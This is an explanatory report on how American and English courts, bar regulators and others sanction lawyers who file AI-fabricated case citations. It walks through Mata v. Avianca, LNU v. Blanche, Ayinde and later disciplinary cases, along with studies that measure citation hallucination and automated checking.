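# How courts, journals and professions punish AI fabrications, and whether this makes AI models more honest

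## What is an AI fabrication, and who can punish one?

An AI fabrication is material that an AI system made up and somebody presented as real, such as a nonexistent court case, research paper, quotation or expert. Fabrications come from errors that judges and engineers usually call hallucinations, in which a model states something false as if it were true. The problem became widely known in June 2023, when the federal judge P. Kevin Castel penalised two New York lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* over a brief that relied on decisions ChatGPT had made up. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that courts worldwide had issued more than 2,000 decisions involving such material by November 2026.

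### How a citation can look right and refer to nothing

American courts identify a decision by a citation in a fixed form. One citation in the *Mata* brief named the parties, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", and then continued with "925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)", which gives the place where the decision should be printed (volume 925 of the third series of the Federal Reporter, page 1339), the court (the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit) and the year. A language model writes a citation a fragment at a time, each time picking something that tends to follow the text so far. The lawyers needed authority for a passenger suing an airline, so a surname against an airline was a likely pair of parties. A volume number and "F.3d" were likely to come next, followed by a page number. Volume 925 does contain appeals decisions from 2019, so the number fits the year. A model working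 without a search tool never looks the case up. The High Court in London made the same point in a footnote to *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), saying that the tools predict which words come next and that what they produce is "a result of their operational design".

Castel checked the details of the invented opinion. The cited page in volume 925 is part of *J.D. v. Azar*, a decision of the appeals court in Washington. The docket number belongs to *Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General*. Two of the three judges named in the opinion sat on the Eleventh Circuit, and the other sat on the Fifth. The Eleventh Circuit's clerk found no party called Varghese in electronic records going back to 2010.

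Academic references can also be partly right and partly wrong. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) had nine small open models write 108,000 references from memory and checked the author, title, venue, year and DOI (a paper's permanent identifier) separately. When asked for fifteen references at a time, the best model overall got the title right in 40% of them, the authors in 13% and the whole reference in 8%. Those models are weak by the standards of late 2026, so we can infer little about current commercial systems from the rates. The pattern of errors is more useful, because it accounts for references with a real title but the wrong authors.

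### Invented sources, false quotations and misrepresented authority

Courts and researchers mostly count three things as AI fabrications. All three appeared in one set of briefs that led the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to discipline two California immigration lawyers in an order, *LNU v. Blanche* (2026).

An invented source does not exist. The lawyers' opening brief cited "Eduardo v. Garland, 28 F.4th 742 (9th Cir. 2022)", and there is no such case. A false quotation attributes words to a real source that does not contain them. The same brief quoted *Kamalthas v. INS*, a real decision, as saying that a finding against an asylum seeker's credibility is not necessarily a "death knell" for a related claim. The sentence appears in a different decision, but the court held that this made no difference. Misrepresented authority is a real source cited for something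 it does not say. The reply brief cited *Singh v. Gonzales* to show that small translation errors do not justify disbelieving an applicant, but *Singh* concerned a late request to reopen a case.

The figure of 2,000 decisions comes from *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris. Charlotin uses the labels "Fabricated", "False Quotes" and "Misrepresented", and a single case can have entries under all three. *Mata* has ten under "Fabricated", one under "False Quotes" and seven under "Misrepresented". Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) tallied incidents up to December 2025 and found that fabricated citations were the most frequent type, with misrepresented precedents and false quotations also common.

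The distinction between invented and misdescribed sources also applies to statutes. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for legal AI agents, uses "Article 1300" of a civil code with only 1,260 articles as an example of an invented source. Its example of a misdescribed source is a real article on joint marital property cited as a rule on joint marital debts. For research papers, *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) separates references to nonexistent papers from references that give the wrong details, such as authors or year, for a real paper.

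Judges define fabrication differently. In *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, a New York ruling that Reason's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* reproduces at length, Magistrate Judge Gabriel Gorenstein counted a citation as fabricated only if nobody could find the case by name, or if the case was not at the location cited and had nothing to do with the point. He excluded wrong page numbers, otherwise correct citations with the wrong case name, and even cases whose holding the lawyer had "completely mischaracterized", though he thought these might deserve sanctions too. The Ninth Circuit did count misrepresentations as hallucinations. It borrowed an argument from a study of commercial legal research tools by Magesh and colleagues: if only invented cases count, then a tool that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954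 school desegregation ruling, would be free of hallucinations. A reported hallucination rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition it is based on.

### Why misrepresented authority is the hardest to catch

A reader can expose an invented case by searching for the citation in a legal database, which will return nothing or a different case, and a false quotation by searching the opinion for the words. A misrepresented authority passes both tests. Somebody has to read the opinion and decide whether it supports the sentence in the brief, and lawyers can disagree about that in good faith. The Ninth Circuit observed that some of these errors are hard to tell from poor legal reasoning, and it suspected that they "may prove more dangerous to our profession in the long run" than invented cases. *AI on Trial*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI),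 had made a similar suggestion about "misgrounded" answers, which state the law correctly but cite a source that does not support them.

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested whether AI models with search tools could find errors planted in excerpts from real appeal briefs. The checker using OpenAI's GPT-5 caught 95.2% of the altered quotations, even though only a word or two had been swapped for a synonym. It caught fewer of the misrepresentations, 83.2%. The lowest rate was 52.8%, for wrong page references, mainly because the page numbers for many cases are available only in the subscription databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. A checker with a subscription would presumably do better.

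Models can miss misrepresentations of a source even when they have its full text. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) tested models on 3,396 one-line claims, each paired with a full New York appeals decision. The models had to judge whether the decision supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither. The strongest models reached 97% accuracy, but models still marked some unsupported claims as supported, and they found missing support harder to detect than contradiction. Accuracy fell most when claims included plausible references to precedents that the decision never mentions. Human readers would probably have similar difficulty, because confirming that support is missing requires reading the whole decision rather than finding one sentence that contradicts the claim.

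All the counts of these errors are too low. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) points out that the public record shows only the errors that someone caught and a court reported. In *LNU*, the government's lawyers filed their answering brief without flagging even the wholly invented cases. If opponents miss those, they probably miss many misrepresentations too, and the counts will understate misrepresentations most.

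### Who is harmed

Castel's opinion in *Mata* lists the people a fake case harms. The opponent spends time and money exposing it. The court loses time it owed to others. The client may lose arguments that real precedents would have supported. Judges find their names on opinions they never wrote, and a company may be described as doing things it never did. Castel also worried that a future litigant would defy a real ruling by pretending to doubt its authenticity. The judge in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025) remarked, in a passage Charlotin quotes, that an apology does not undo most of this, because by then the opponent has paid for the checking and the case has stalled.

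The false text can also spread. Castel attached the invented *Varghese* opinion to his own opinion as a warning, and Westlaw and Lexis initially included its full text, with working links from its citations to other fake cases. According to the UNC library, the companies replaced the text with an image within days.

Outside the courts, fabrications harm readers and the people or organizations they name. A June 2026 complaint on Techdirt's *hallucinations* page is about a site called News-USA Today, which within two months had quoted five nonexistent experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a real digital rights group. Readers had no easy way of knowing that the foundation had not said those things.

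### Four kinds of authority

Different bodies can respond to a fabrication, and each has a hold on something different.

A judge has power over the filing and over whoever signed it. American federal trial judges mainly use Rule 11, under which the signer vouches for a document after reasonable inquiry. A judge who suspects a fabrication typically issues a show-cause order, which requires the signer to explain why the court should not impose a sanction. The Ninth Circuit, applying the equivalent rules for appeals, stressed that a lawyer breaks them by signing and filing a document that contains false citations. Using AI for research and drafting does not in itself break the rules, and it generally does not matter whether a false citation came from a machine or from the lawyer's "own natural intelligence". The High Court in London listed what an English judge can do: criticise the lawyer publicly,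 order the lawyer to pay costs, strike out the case, refer the lawyer to a regulator, begin proceedings for contempt of court, or send the papers to the police.

A licensing body controls a professional's right to practise, and its penalties run from a reprimand to loss of the licence. In England and Wales, the Bar Standards Board regulates barristers and the Solicitors Regulation Authority regulates solicitors. The High Court considered that a lawyer who puts false citations before a court has probably broken the regulator's rules and should usually be referred to it. Courts can also exclude lawyers from their own proceedings. In *LNU*, the Ninth Circuit suspended both men from practising before it for six months, but left their California licences to the state authorities. Neither kind of exclusion has much effect on people who represent themselves, because they have no licence to lose.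 According to Hicks, these people account for most of the decisions in Charlotin's database.

A journal can correct a paper or retract it, which means formally telling readers that they should no longer rely on it. It cannot fine the author or end their career, although a university or funder may act on the journal's findings.

A civil court can order compensation. A client may sue a lawyer for negligence, and someone falsely described in a fabrication may sue for defamation. The Bar Council, which represents barristers, warned its members of both risks in guidance that the High Court quoted. A civil claim is also the most obvious way to hold an AI developer liable, since the developer doesn't sign briefs, hold a licence to practise law or write the papers.

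### Sanction and liability

A sanction is a penalty for misconduct, while liability is a duty to compensate someone for a loss. A judge can impose a sanction under Rule 11 without finding that anyone lost anything, but must limit it to what will deter the lawyer and others from repeating the misconduct. According to *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026), a client suing for malpractice must prove that the lawyer breached a duty and that the breach caused damage, such as a dismissed case, a lost claim or extra legal expense.

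In *LNU*, the clients won their appeal and would probably struggle to show that the invented cases had caused them much loss, yet their lawyers received fines and suspensions. The reverse can also happen, when a mistake that no judge notices loses a client a good claim. Some orders mix punishment with compensation. An English court can make a wasted costs order only if a lawyer's improper, unreasonable or negligent conduct caused a party unnecessary expense, which the lawyer then bears.

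### Carelessness and knowing falsehood

Whether a fake citation is a mistake or a lie depends on what the person who filed it knew. Under American professional rules, as Restrepo and colleagues read them, a lawyer who unknowingly files an invented case has failed in competence and diligence. The duty of candour, which forbids knowingly making false statements to a court, applies if the lawyer learns or has strong reason to suspect that the case is fake and still relies on it. This was decisive in *Mata*, where Castel found bad faith in the lawyers' "conscious avoidance" and in their misleading statements after the court had asked for copies of the decisions. He said the record would look quite different if they had admitted the truth early.

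English law punishes the knowing use of false material much more heavily than carelessness. Contempt of court carries up to two years in prison and requires that the person knew the material was false or had no honest belief that it was true; negligence is not enough. Deliberately using false material to interfere with justice can amount to perverting the course of justice, which carries a maximum sentence of life in prison. The High Court knew of one barrister who went to prison for twelve months over a planted authority, in a case that did not involve AI. Recklessness falls between carelessness and knowledge, and the barristers' code forbids misleading a court recklessly as well as knowingly.

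Judges have to infer what a lawyer knew. The lawyers in *LNU* said that "Eduardo v. Garland" was a typing error for *Udo v. Garland*. The Ninth Circuit concluded that they knew this explanation was false when they gave it, because the volume and page numbers also differed and *Udo* did not support their point. Some judges go further. Gorenstein cited repeated findings by courts in his circuit, which includes New York, that presenting hallucinated cases as valid law is bad faith in itself. Taken literally, that would leave little room for an innocent mistake. But the lawyer before him had also evaded his questions and filed more false citations afterwards. Restrepo and colleagues also point to *United States v. Cohen*, where the court imposed no sanction because nobody had established bad faith.

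The Ninth Circuit said that a lawyer who discovers a fabrication in a filing must immediately tell the court and the opponent, and must explain what kind of error it is and how it came about, including any use of AI. Replacing the fabricated case with a real one and calling the original an "error" does not meet this duty of candour.

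## What penalties do courts impose for filing invented cases?

American judges have responded to invented cases with penalties ranging from a warning to judgment against the lawyer's client. Fines commonly run from a few hundred dollars to about $10,000. Judges mostly reserve heavier penalties for lawyers who repeat the offence or mislead the court about it, and such behaviour was decisive in the first well-known case.

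### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case because Mata had missed the two-year time limit in the Montreal Convention, the treaty on airline liability. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused that limit. Schwartz's firm worked mainly in state courts, and its research subscription gave him little access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of search engine. He asked it to argue the point, then to provide supporting cases, then to show him more, and Judge Castel found that it had made the cases up.

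Schwartz could not appear in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief and filed it on 1 March. LoDuca had read it for style but had not looked up any of the cases. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases, and named seven. LoDuca forwarded this reply to Schwartz without reading it, and neither man withdrew the brief. Castel searched for the cases, also could not find several of them, and on 11 April ordered LoDuca to produce copies.

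LoDuca asked for more time, falsely saying that he was on vacation, when it was Schwartz who was away. On 25 April LoDuca swore to an affidavit that Schwartz had written, with excerpts from the invented decisions attached. Schwartz had looked for the *Varghese* decision and failed to find it, but he left that out of the affidavit. Schwartz first admitted using ChatGPT on 25 May, three weeks after Castel had issued a show-cause order, and wrote that he had used it to "supplement" his research. At the hearing in June he conceded that he had done almost no other research.

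Castel found that LoDuca had acted in bad faith by signing without checking the citations at all, though he wrote that a poor check might have been merely unreasonable. He found that Schwartz had strong reason to think that *Varghese* did not exist and had avoided confirming it. He ordered the two lawyers and their firm to jointly pay $5,000 into court and to send his opinion to Mata and to every judge falsely named as an author of the fake cases. He did not impose a larger penalty because the publicity had already been severe, he believed the lawyers' remorse, they had no disciplinary record, and the firm had arranged training. He awarded Avianca no legal fees because it had not asked for them.

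### Rule 11 and the other legal tools

Under Rule 11, anyone who signs a court filing, lawyer or not, certifies that its legal arguments rest on existing law, which does not include invented cases, or on a serious argument for changing the law. The rule also covers later reliance on the filing, so a lawyer who learns that a case is fake and leaves it in a pending motion can break the rule again.

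The standard for imposing sanctions depends on who starts the process. An opponent who wants sanctions must first give the filer 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing. If the filer does nothing, the judge need only find that the filing was objectively unreasonable. When a judge issues a show-cause order without such a request, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York and Connecticut, requires a finding of subjective bad faith, because the same judge makes the accusation, finds the facts and decides the penalty.

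This gives judges in those states a reason to interpret bad faith broadly. A federal judge in Albany fined a lawyer $1,500 in April 2026 after finding that his failure to keep fabricated citations out of a brief was bad faith, according to Mealey's *Lawyer Hit With $1,500 Sanction Over Fabricated Cites* (2026). Castel had described sloppy research as merely unreasonable. If failing to check citations counts as bad faith, the bad-faith requirement protects very few lawyers.

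Rule 11 also limits who can receive the money. A judge acting on their own initiative can order a penalty payable to the court, but can make the filer pay the opponent's legal fees under the rule only if the opponent has asked for sanctions. Judges can also award fees under two other powers. One is the court's inherent power to control its own proceedings, which also requires bad faith and can be used to disqualify a lawyer or end the case. The other is a federal statute, Section 1927, aimed at lawyers who multiply proceedings "unreasonably and vexatiously". Castel declined to use it in *Mata* because he found that the fake cases had done several kinds of harm but had not been a delaying tactic.

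Some state court rules apply regardless of the lawyer's state of mind. Alabama's appellate courts can award damages and double costs for a frivolous appeal. In *Laurie Ibach and Mark Stewart v. Bruce Stewart*, Justice McCool (2026) wrote for the Alabama Supreme Court that citing invented cases wastes the same resources whether the lawyer does it intentionally, recklessly or negligently.

### From a warning to removal from the case

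The mildest response is a warning. In one case described in *AI sanction cases archive* (2025), a plaintiff cited invented decisions in objections to recommendations in the case. A district judge would normally consider proper objections afresh, but this judge declined to and adopted the recommendations. The judge imposed no financial penalty but warned the plaintiff that further misuse of AI could bring sanctions.

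Some judges order lawyers to take training instead of making them pay. In May 2026 Judge Stacey Neumann told a lawyer in Maine to take a course on generative AI and to set up checking procedures at her firm, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026).

Fines are harder to predict. In *Mid Central Operating Engineers Health and Welfare Fund v. HoosierVac* (2025), a lawyer filed three briefs with nonexistent cases in an Indiana federal court. The magistrate judge recommended a fine of $15,000, or $5,000 per brief, but the district judge reduced it to $6,000. In a San Francisco case, the sanction was $1,001, as Mealey's reported in *Attorney Hit With $1,001 Sanction, CLE For Fake Citations* (2026). The court probably chose that amount because California lawyers must report sanctions of $1,000 or more to the State Bar.

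A judge can also make lawyers or their firm pay the opponent's costs. In February 2026 a New York state judge fined two lawyers $1,000 each and made their firm pay $8,000 towards the other side's work on the fakes, according to Mealey's *N.Y. Justice Says AI Train Has Arrived For Lawyers* (2026). The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court for four states including Tennessee, went further in *Whiting v. City of Athens* (2026). In a passage that McCool quotes, it held that courts can and should fine lawyers to reimburse the court itself, whose judges and staff had to verify every citation. Castel, by contrast, had described a Rule 11 penalty as a deterrent, not compensation.

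Striking a filing can do more harm than a fine. In *Buchanan v. Vuori* (2025), a wage dispute, the workers' lawyer used AI-generated citations in a motion asking the court to approve a settlement. The magistrate judge fined the lawyer only $250, but struck the motion without permission to refile it and referred the lawyer to the court's conduct committee (Maatman, Noelle and Underwood, 2026, *AI Hallucinated Case Citations Prompt Sanctions And Delay Class Action Settlement*). Striking the motion stalled the settlement for the workers, who had done nothing wrong.

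In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge removed three lawyers from a case for filing two motions with five citations that ChatGPT had invented, according to ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers*. The lawyers, from the firm Butler Snow, were defending a former Alabama prisons commissioner in a civil rights case. Only one of them had used ChatGPT, but Judge Anna Manasco reprimanded all three and referred them to their licensing authorities. She also ordered them to show her decision to their clients, opposing lawyers and judges in all their pending cases, according to Legal AI Governance, an online tracker of such decisions. Manasco thought the steady supply of new cases of invented citations proved that fines and embarrassment did not work.

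This penalty was much harsher than the one in *Mata*, even though these lawyers had not spent months defending the fake citations. Manasco reasoned that it would deter others, which Rule 11 allows, but this means a lawyer's penalty can rise because of what other lawyers have done. The removal also burdened the client, which had to find new lawyers. Route Fifty's *Federal judge removes attorneys from Alabama DOC lawsuit after AI fabricated citations* (2025) reported that she suspended the case for 30 days to give the state time to do so.

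A bar referral, which Manasco combined with the other penalties, leaves any decision about the lawyer's licence to the body that issued it, so the referral is not itself a punishment.

### When the client loses the case

In 2026, two courts went as far as ending the case. The first was a federal court in New York. Steven Feldman represented Affable Avenue, one of several sellers a toy company had sued for trademark infringement. In June 2025 he filed a motion to dismiss that cited at least thirteen nonexistent cases. Joel MacMull, the lawyer for another defendant, sent him a list of the errors and asked him to withdraw the motion. Feldman instead asked MacMull to check his next draft, and claimed he had already told the court.

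He had not, so MacMull did. Judge Katherine Polk Failla then issued a show-cause order, as she recounts in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* (2026). Feldman's answer attributed a quotation to *Mata* that actually came from a law firm's article about the case. While he waited for his hearing, he filed another brief that cited a nonexistent case. Under oath, he said that he had put the first brief through three rounds of AI review, and admitted that he had not fully checked the citations himself.

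Before ending a case as a penalty, judges in New York's federal courts weigh five things:

- whether the lawyer acted in bad faith
- how far the misconduct harmed the other side
- whether it formed a pattern
- whether and when the lawyer corrected it
- whether it is likely to happen again

Failla found all five against Feldman and gave particular weight to the pattern. In February 2026 she struck the motion and entered a default judgment, so Affable lost without a decision on whether it had infringed the trademark. She left damages for later. In October she ordered Feldman to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the fakes, and noted that he had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

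Failla relied on a 1962 Supreme Court decision under which clients are bound by what their lawyers do. Rule 11 bars judges from fining a represented client for the lawyer's baseless legal argument, but a default judgment is not formally a fine, and Failla also invoked her inherent power. Still, Affable will probably pay damages because its lawyer would not check his citations, and its remaining remedy is to sue him.

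The Alabama Supreme Court argued openly about this problem in *Ibach*. Two siblings had sued their uncle over their grandparents' trusts, lost because they had sued too late, and appealed. Their lawyer, Perry Hall, filed an opening brief full of invented cases and quotations, which the uncle's lawyers exposed. In a footnote to his reply brief, Hall apologised for two misquoted articles and promised that "the mistake will not recur". Two sentences later, he cited two cases that do not exist, and the court found many more fakes in the rest of the brief.

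In April 2026 the court dismissed the appeal. It ordered Hall to pay $17,200, the uncle's estimated cost of answering the fake cases, though Hall had already paid it. The court also charged him double court costs, referred him to the State Bar, and barred him from filing anything more in that court without another lawyer's signature. Justice Cook agreed only because the conduct was so extreme, and wrote that courts should generally sanction the lawyer and that dismissal should be among the last options. Justice Sellers dissented from the dismissal. He could not imagine that the siblings had approved the fake cases, and he would have decided the appeal on its merits, though he thought they would lose.

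Sellers seems to have the stronger argument. The same side would have won under his approach, and the siblings would have learned that they lost because of the law. His approach requires judges to do the research that the lawyer failed to do, a burden the majority resented. But in a closer case, dismissal could make a client lose a good appeal.

### What moves the penalty up or down

Judges say that candour helps, and it often does, but it doesn't reliably reduce the penalty. In November 2025 a Connecticut federal judge noted a lawyer's remorse and fined the lawyer $500 for a brief full of false citations, as Sawicki reported in *Conn. Atty Fined $500 For AI-Generated Errors In Wage Suit* (2025). The following summer another Connecticut lawyer expressed remorse and promised to change how he checked his work, but he had to pay $3,500 because the judge still found bad faith, according to Law360's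 *Conn. Atty To Fork Over $3,500 For AI Errors*. He had filed two faulty motions, which may account for part of the difference.

Lawyers who volunteer their errors can still face an inquiry. In a Delaware patent case, a lawyer told the court that his use of AI had put multiple errors into a joint brief, and the judge still ordered him to show cause, as Choe-Groves recounts in *Disruptive Resources, LLC v. Ballistic Barrier Products Inc*. Lawyers who persist after being warned do not always receive a heavy penalty either. Bloomberg Law's *Bankruptcy Judge Reprimands Ex-Gordon Rees Lawyer for AI Citations* reports that a judge called one lawyer's misuse of AI "particularly egregious" because the other parties and the court had repeatedly pointed out the flaws, but the sanction was a reprimand.

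Repetition has a more consistent effect on penalties. Both lawyers whose clients lost their cases in 2026 had filed new fakes after being caught filing earlier ones. However, the San Francisco judge who chose the $1,001 penalty said that a single instance was enough, though repetition would be worse. In *Versant Funding LLC v. Teras Breakbulk Ocean Navigation Enterprises LLC* (2025), a Florida federal court sanctioned lawyers over one invented case.

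Courts mostly hold seniority against a lawyer. Schwartz testified that he had thought "F.3d" in a citation meant "federal district, third department", and Castel did not believe that someone with some thirty years in litigation would think this. In a January 2026 case, a senior lawyer from New York had filed a memorandum written by a new lawyer under her supervision, whom she then fired. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania faulted her for not reading the cases and for not treating the mistake as a chance to teach. She had to pay $4,000 to a legal aid organisation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026).

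### People without a lawyer

Rule 11 requires an inquiry that is "reasonable under the circumstances", which leaves room for leniency towards self-represented litigants. People without legal training may not know that a chatbot can invent cases, or how to check that a case exists. Legal databases are expensive, and even Feldman cited the cost of a subscription in his defence. Many people represent themselves because they cannot afford a lawyer, and a fine they cannot pay is unlikely to deter anyone.

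Invented cases create the same burden for the opposing party whoever files them. In *Williams v. SETC Pros* (2025), listed in the law firm Ropes & Gray's survey of court orders on AI, a self-represented plaintiff cited nonexistent cases when asking a Delaware court for an emergency order. The defendant had to answer an urgent request while working out which of its authorities were real. If the judge only warns the plaintiff, the defendant pays for that work. If judges are most lenient to self-represented litigants, who file most of the fakes, opponents will bear most of the total cost.

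In *Kruse v. Karlen* (2024), the Missouri Court of Appeals dismissed a self-represented man's appeal after finding that only two of his 24 case citations were genuine. It also ordered him to pay $10,000 towards his opponent's legal fees, twice the penalty in *Mata*. He said he had paid an online consultant to write the brief.

The case for leniency is convincing for punishment but much weaker for compensation. A fine is meant to deter, and a warning may be enough to deter someone who honestly did not know. Compensation pays for the opponent's extra work, which is the same whether or not the person knew, though a judge can reasonably consider what they can afford. Someone who has already been clearly warned can no longer plead ignorance.

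Invented citations can be worse when the opponent is the one without a lawyer. A company's lawyers can usually expose a fake in an afternoon, but someone without database access may believe it. In the $500 Connecticut case, the judge was concerned that the false citations could have misled an opponent who had no lawyer.

### Co-signers, firms and opponents

Federal courts often require an out-of-state lawyer to work with local counsel, a lawyer admitted to practice in that court, who may do little more than sign and file. LoDuca played a similar role in *Mata*. Judges have since rejected the idea that such a signature is a formality. In the Pennsylvania case, the local lawyer had signed at the senior lawyer's request, and the judge found that both had broken their duties. He did not fine the local lawyer but ordered him to share his firm's new AI policy with a Philadelphia lawyers' group.

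A Delaware magistrate judge drew a similar line in November 2026. The judge found that three lawyers had violated the rules of professional conduct but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third was local counsel, who received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors anyway, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. Local counsel therefore have a duty to check the brief, but so far courts have punished them less for neglecting it. That is fair to the individual, but it weakens the check, because a second signature is useful only if the signer reads the brief.

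Under Rule 11, a law firm shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional. Schwartz and LoDuca's firm was jointly liable for the $5,000. In June 2026, a New York appeals court fined a lawyer $8,000 and his firm $2,500, as Mealey's reported in *AI-Fake Cites Net New York Attorney, Firm $10,500 In Sanctions* (2026). Butler Snow avoided a penalty, partly because it had had a written policy since 2023 requiring approval and independent checking of AI work, although its lawyers had ignored it. A policy can thus protect a firm even when it fails to stop invented cases, so firms have more reason to write policies than to enforce them.

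Whether opponents recover their legal fees can depend on whether they reported the fakes. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which 21 of 23 case quotations were made up. The other side asked for its legal fees, but the court refused because the opposing lawyers had not reported the fakes and seemed to have learned of them from the court's order. MacMull, who had reported Feldman's fakes within days, got his fees.

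*Noland* withholds payment from lawyers who miss an opponent's fabrications but does not penalise them. That is defensible, since they spent nothing on exposing the fabrications. Prompt checking is practical: in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, in Delaware's Court of Chancery, the defendants identified invented citations and quotations five days after the plaintiffs filed them. But the opponent has to pay for this work before any court orders repayment, and MacMull got his order for payment sixteen months after his first email to Feldman.

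In June 2026, Judge Sharion Aycock sanctioned the lawyers on both sides of a Mississippi case and removed them all. Each side had filed hallucinated sources of its own, and both later filed corrections, according to Mississippi Free Press' *AI hallucinations prompt Mississippi judge to boot all lawyers from case*. When both sides rely on unchecked AI output, the judge may be the only person who reads the cases they cite.

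### The English approach

The High Court's *Ayinde* judgment of June 2025 dealt with two cases. In the first, a very junior barrister had cited five nonexistent authorities in a housing claim against a London council. Another judge had already ordered her and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each in wasted costs. In the second, a claim for about £89 million against Qatar National Bank, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The client had done the legal research himself with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking it.

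The High Court referred the barrister and the solicitors to their regulators but added no fines. It thought there was enough evidence to begin contempt proceedings against the barrister but decided not to, partly because of her inexperience, the public criticism she had already faced, and doubts about how others had trained and supervised her. It warned that this decision was not a precedent. The solicitor in the bank case had not known that the authorities were false, so contempt did not arise.

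Financial penalties play a smaller part in England than in most of the American cases, and the money goes to the opponent. The High Court also said that guidance on AI had not been enough by itself, and that heads of barristers' chambers and managing partners of law firms must take practical steps to make lawyers follow it. It said judges in future cases would ask whether they had done so.

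## When do lawyers lose their licence, and what happens when a judge relies on an invented case?

Professional discipline is slower than a court's sanction but can be far more severe. A judge penalises conduct in one case, while a licensing body can consider all of a lawyer's work for clients and stop them practising. The Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspended Arleesha Wilson in November 2026 for many kinds of misconduct, of which invented cases were only one. Judges are harder to discipline, and the two American federal judges who withdrew orders containing fabrications in 2025 have kept their posts.

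### How a discipline case works

In Ohio, a bar association or the state's disciplinary counsel files a complaint with the Board of Professional Conduct. The board holds a hearing and recommends a penalty, and the state Supreme Court decides. The outcomes in the board's index of decisions are dismissal of the complaint, public reprimand, suspension for a fixed term, indefinite suspension and disbarment. Other states follow similar steps.

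In disciplinary cases, the accuser must usually prove misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the balance of probabilities used in most civil claims. It requires "a firm belief or conviction, without hesitancy", according to a passage that Judge Robert Numbers of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina quoted in *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026). Numbers was deciding on a court sanction in that case and applied the same standard, so the two processes can require the same level of proof.

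Discipline comes late because the regulator often waits for the court case to finish and then holds its own hearing. About a year and a half passed between Wilson's brief and her suspension. A lawyer can normally keep taking clients in the meantime.

A charge over invented cases can rest not only on the duties of competence and candour but also on the rules on supervision, which require managers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that junior lawyers and assistants behave properly. In Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024, the American Bar Association, whose model rules most states have adapted, explained how these duties apply to the use of AI. It told lawyers to understand what their tool can and cannot do, and to check its output as thoroughly as the tool and the task require. They must review anything they submit to a court, including the citations, and correct the errors. Firms should set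 policies on AI and train their staff.

Under the opinion, a lawyer may also need a client's informed consent before entering the client's information into a tool that learns from it, and a lawyer who bills by the hour may charge only for the hours actually worked. The opinion is advisory because the states license lawyers, and it created no new offence.

### Arleesha Wilson's suspension

Wilson represented a security company that was suing the city of Cleveland in federal court. In 2025 she filed a brief opposing the city's request to dismiss the lawsuit. About two weeks later the city told the court that four of the cases she cited did not exist and that others did not contain the words she had quoted (Court News Ohio, *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations*, 2026). The judge could not find the four cases either, and gave Wilson until September to produce them or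 explain why she could not. She filed 1,395 pages of case law, which she said included every case in her brief, but the four cases were missing.

At a contempt hearing, she offered three other cases with slightly different names or from other courts and years. She did not admit that she had used AI, or that she could not find the four cases, until the judge questioned her. The judge also found that she had misrepresented seven real cases. In October he ordered her to pay $7,500 and to send his order to her client, the Cleveland bar association and the state court that was about to take the case back. She agreed to pay $250 a month. By her disciplinary hearing in March 2026, she had paid nothing and had not sent the order to the state court. The board found that she had argued a position without legal support and knowingly disobeyed a court.

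The bar association's complaint against Wilson covered five client matters, though the title of Payne's *The Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspends a lawyer for citing fake cases* (2026) mentions only the one involving AI. In another, a couple she had represented in a dispute over a roof won a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her. The penalty for the invented cases was a little over 1% of the more than $647,000 she owed in all.

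Two Ohio cases with no reported AI use offer a comparison for Wilson's penalty. The same court indefinitely suspended a lawyer who had added $859,464 to medical bills in 399 cases, and he must wait at least two years before he can apply to return, according to WFMJ's *Boardman attorney indefinitely suspended from law practice for insurance fraud*. It suspended another lawyer for two years, with six months stayed, for taking money from three clients without doing the work, lying to a judge and posing as his own assistant, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Neglecting Case, Lying to Judge*. Wilson's penalty is therefore roughly what one would expect for a lawyer who failed several clients, deceived a court and ignored its orders, and she might well have received it without the AI brief.

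Colorado's *People v. Crabill* (2023) is better evidence of how lawyers are punished for invented cases alone. Zachariah Crabill filed a motion citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, discovered the problem before the hearing and said nothing. When the judge raised doubts about the cases, he falsely blamed an intern. The state's disciplinary judge suspended him for a year and a day but required him to serve only ninety days if he completed two years of probation.

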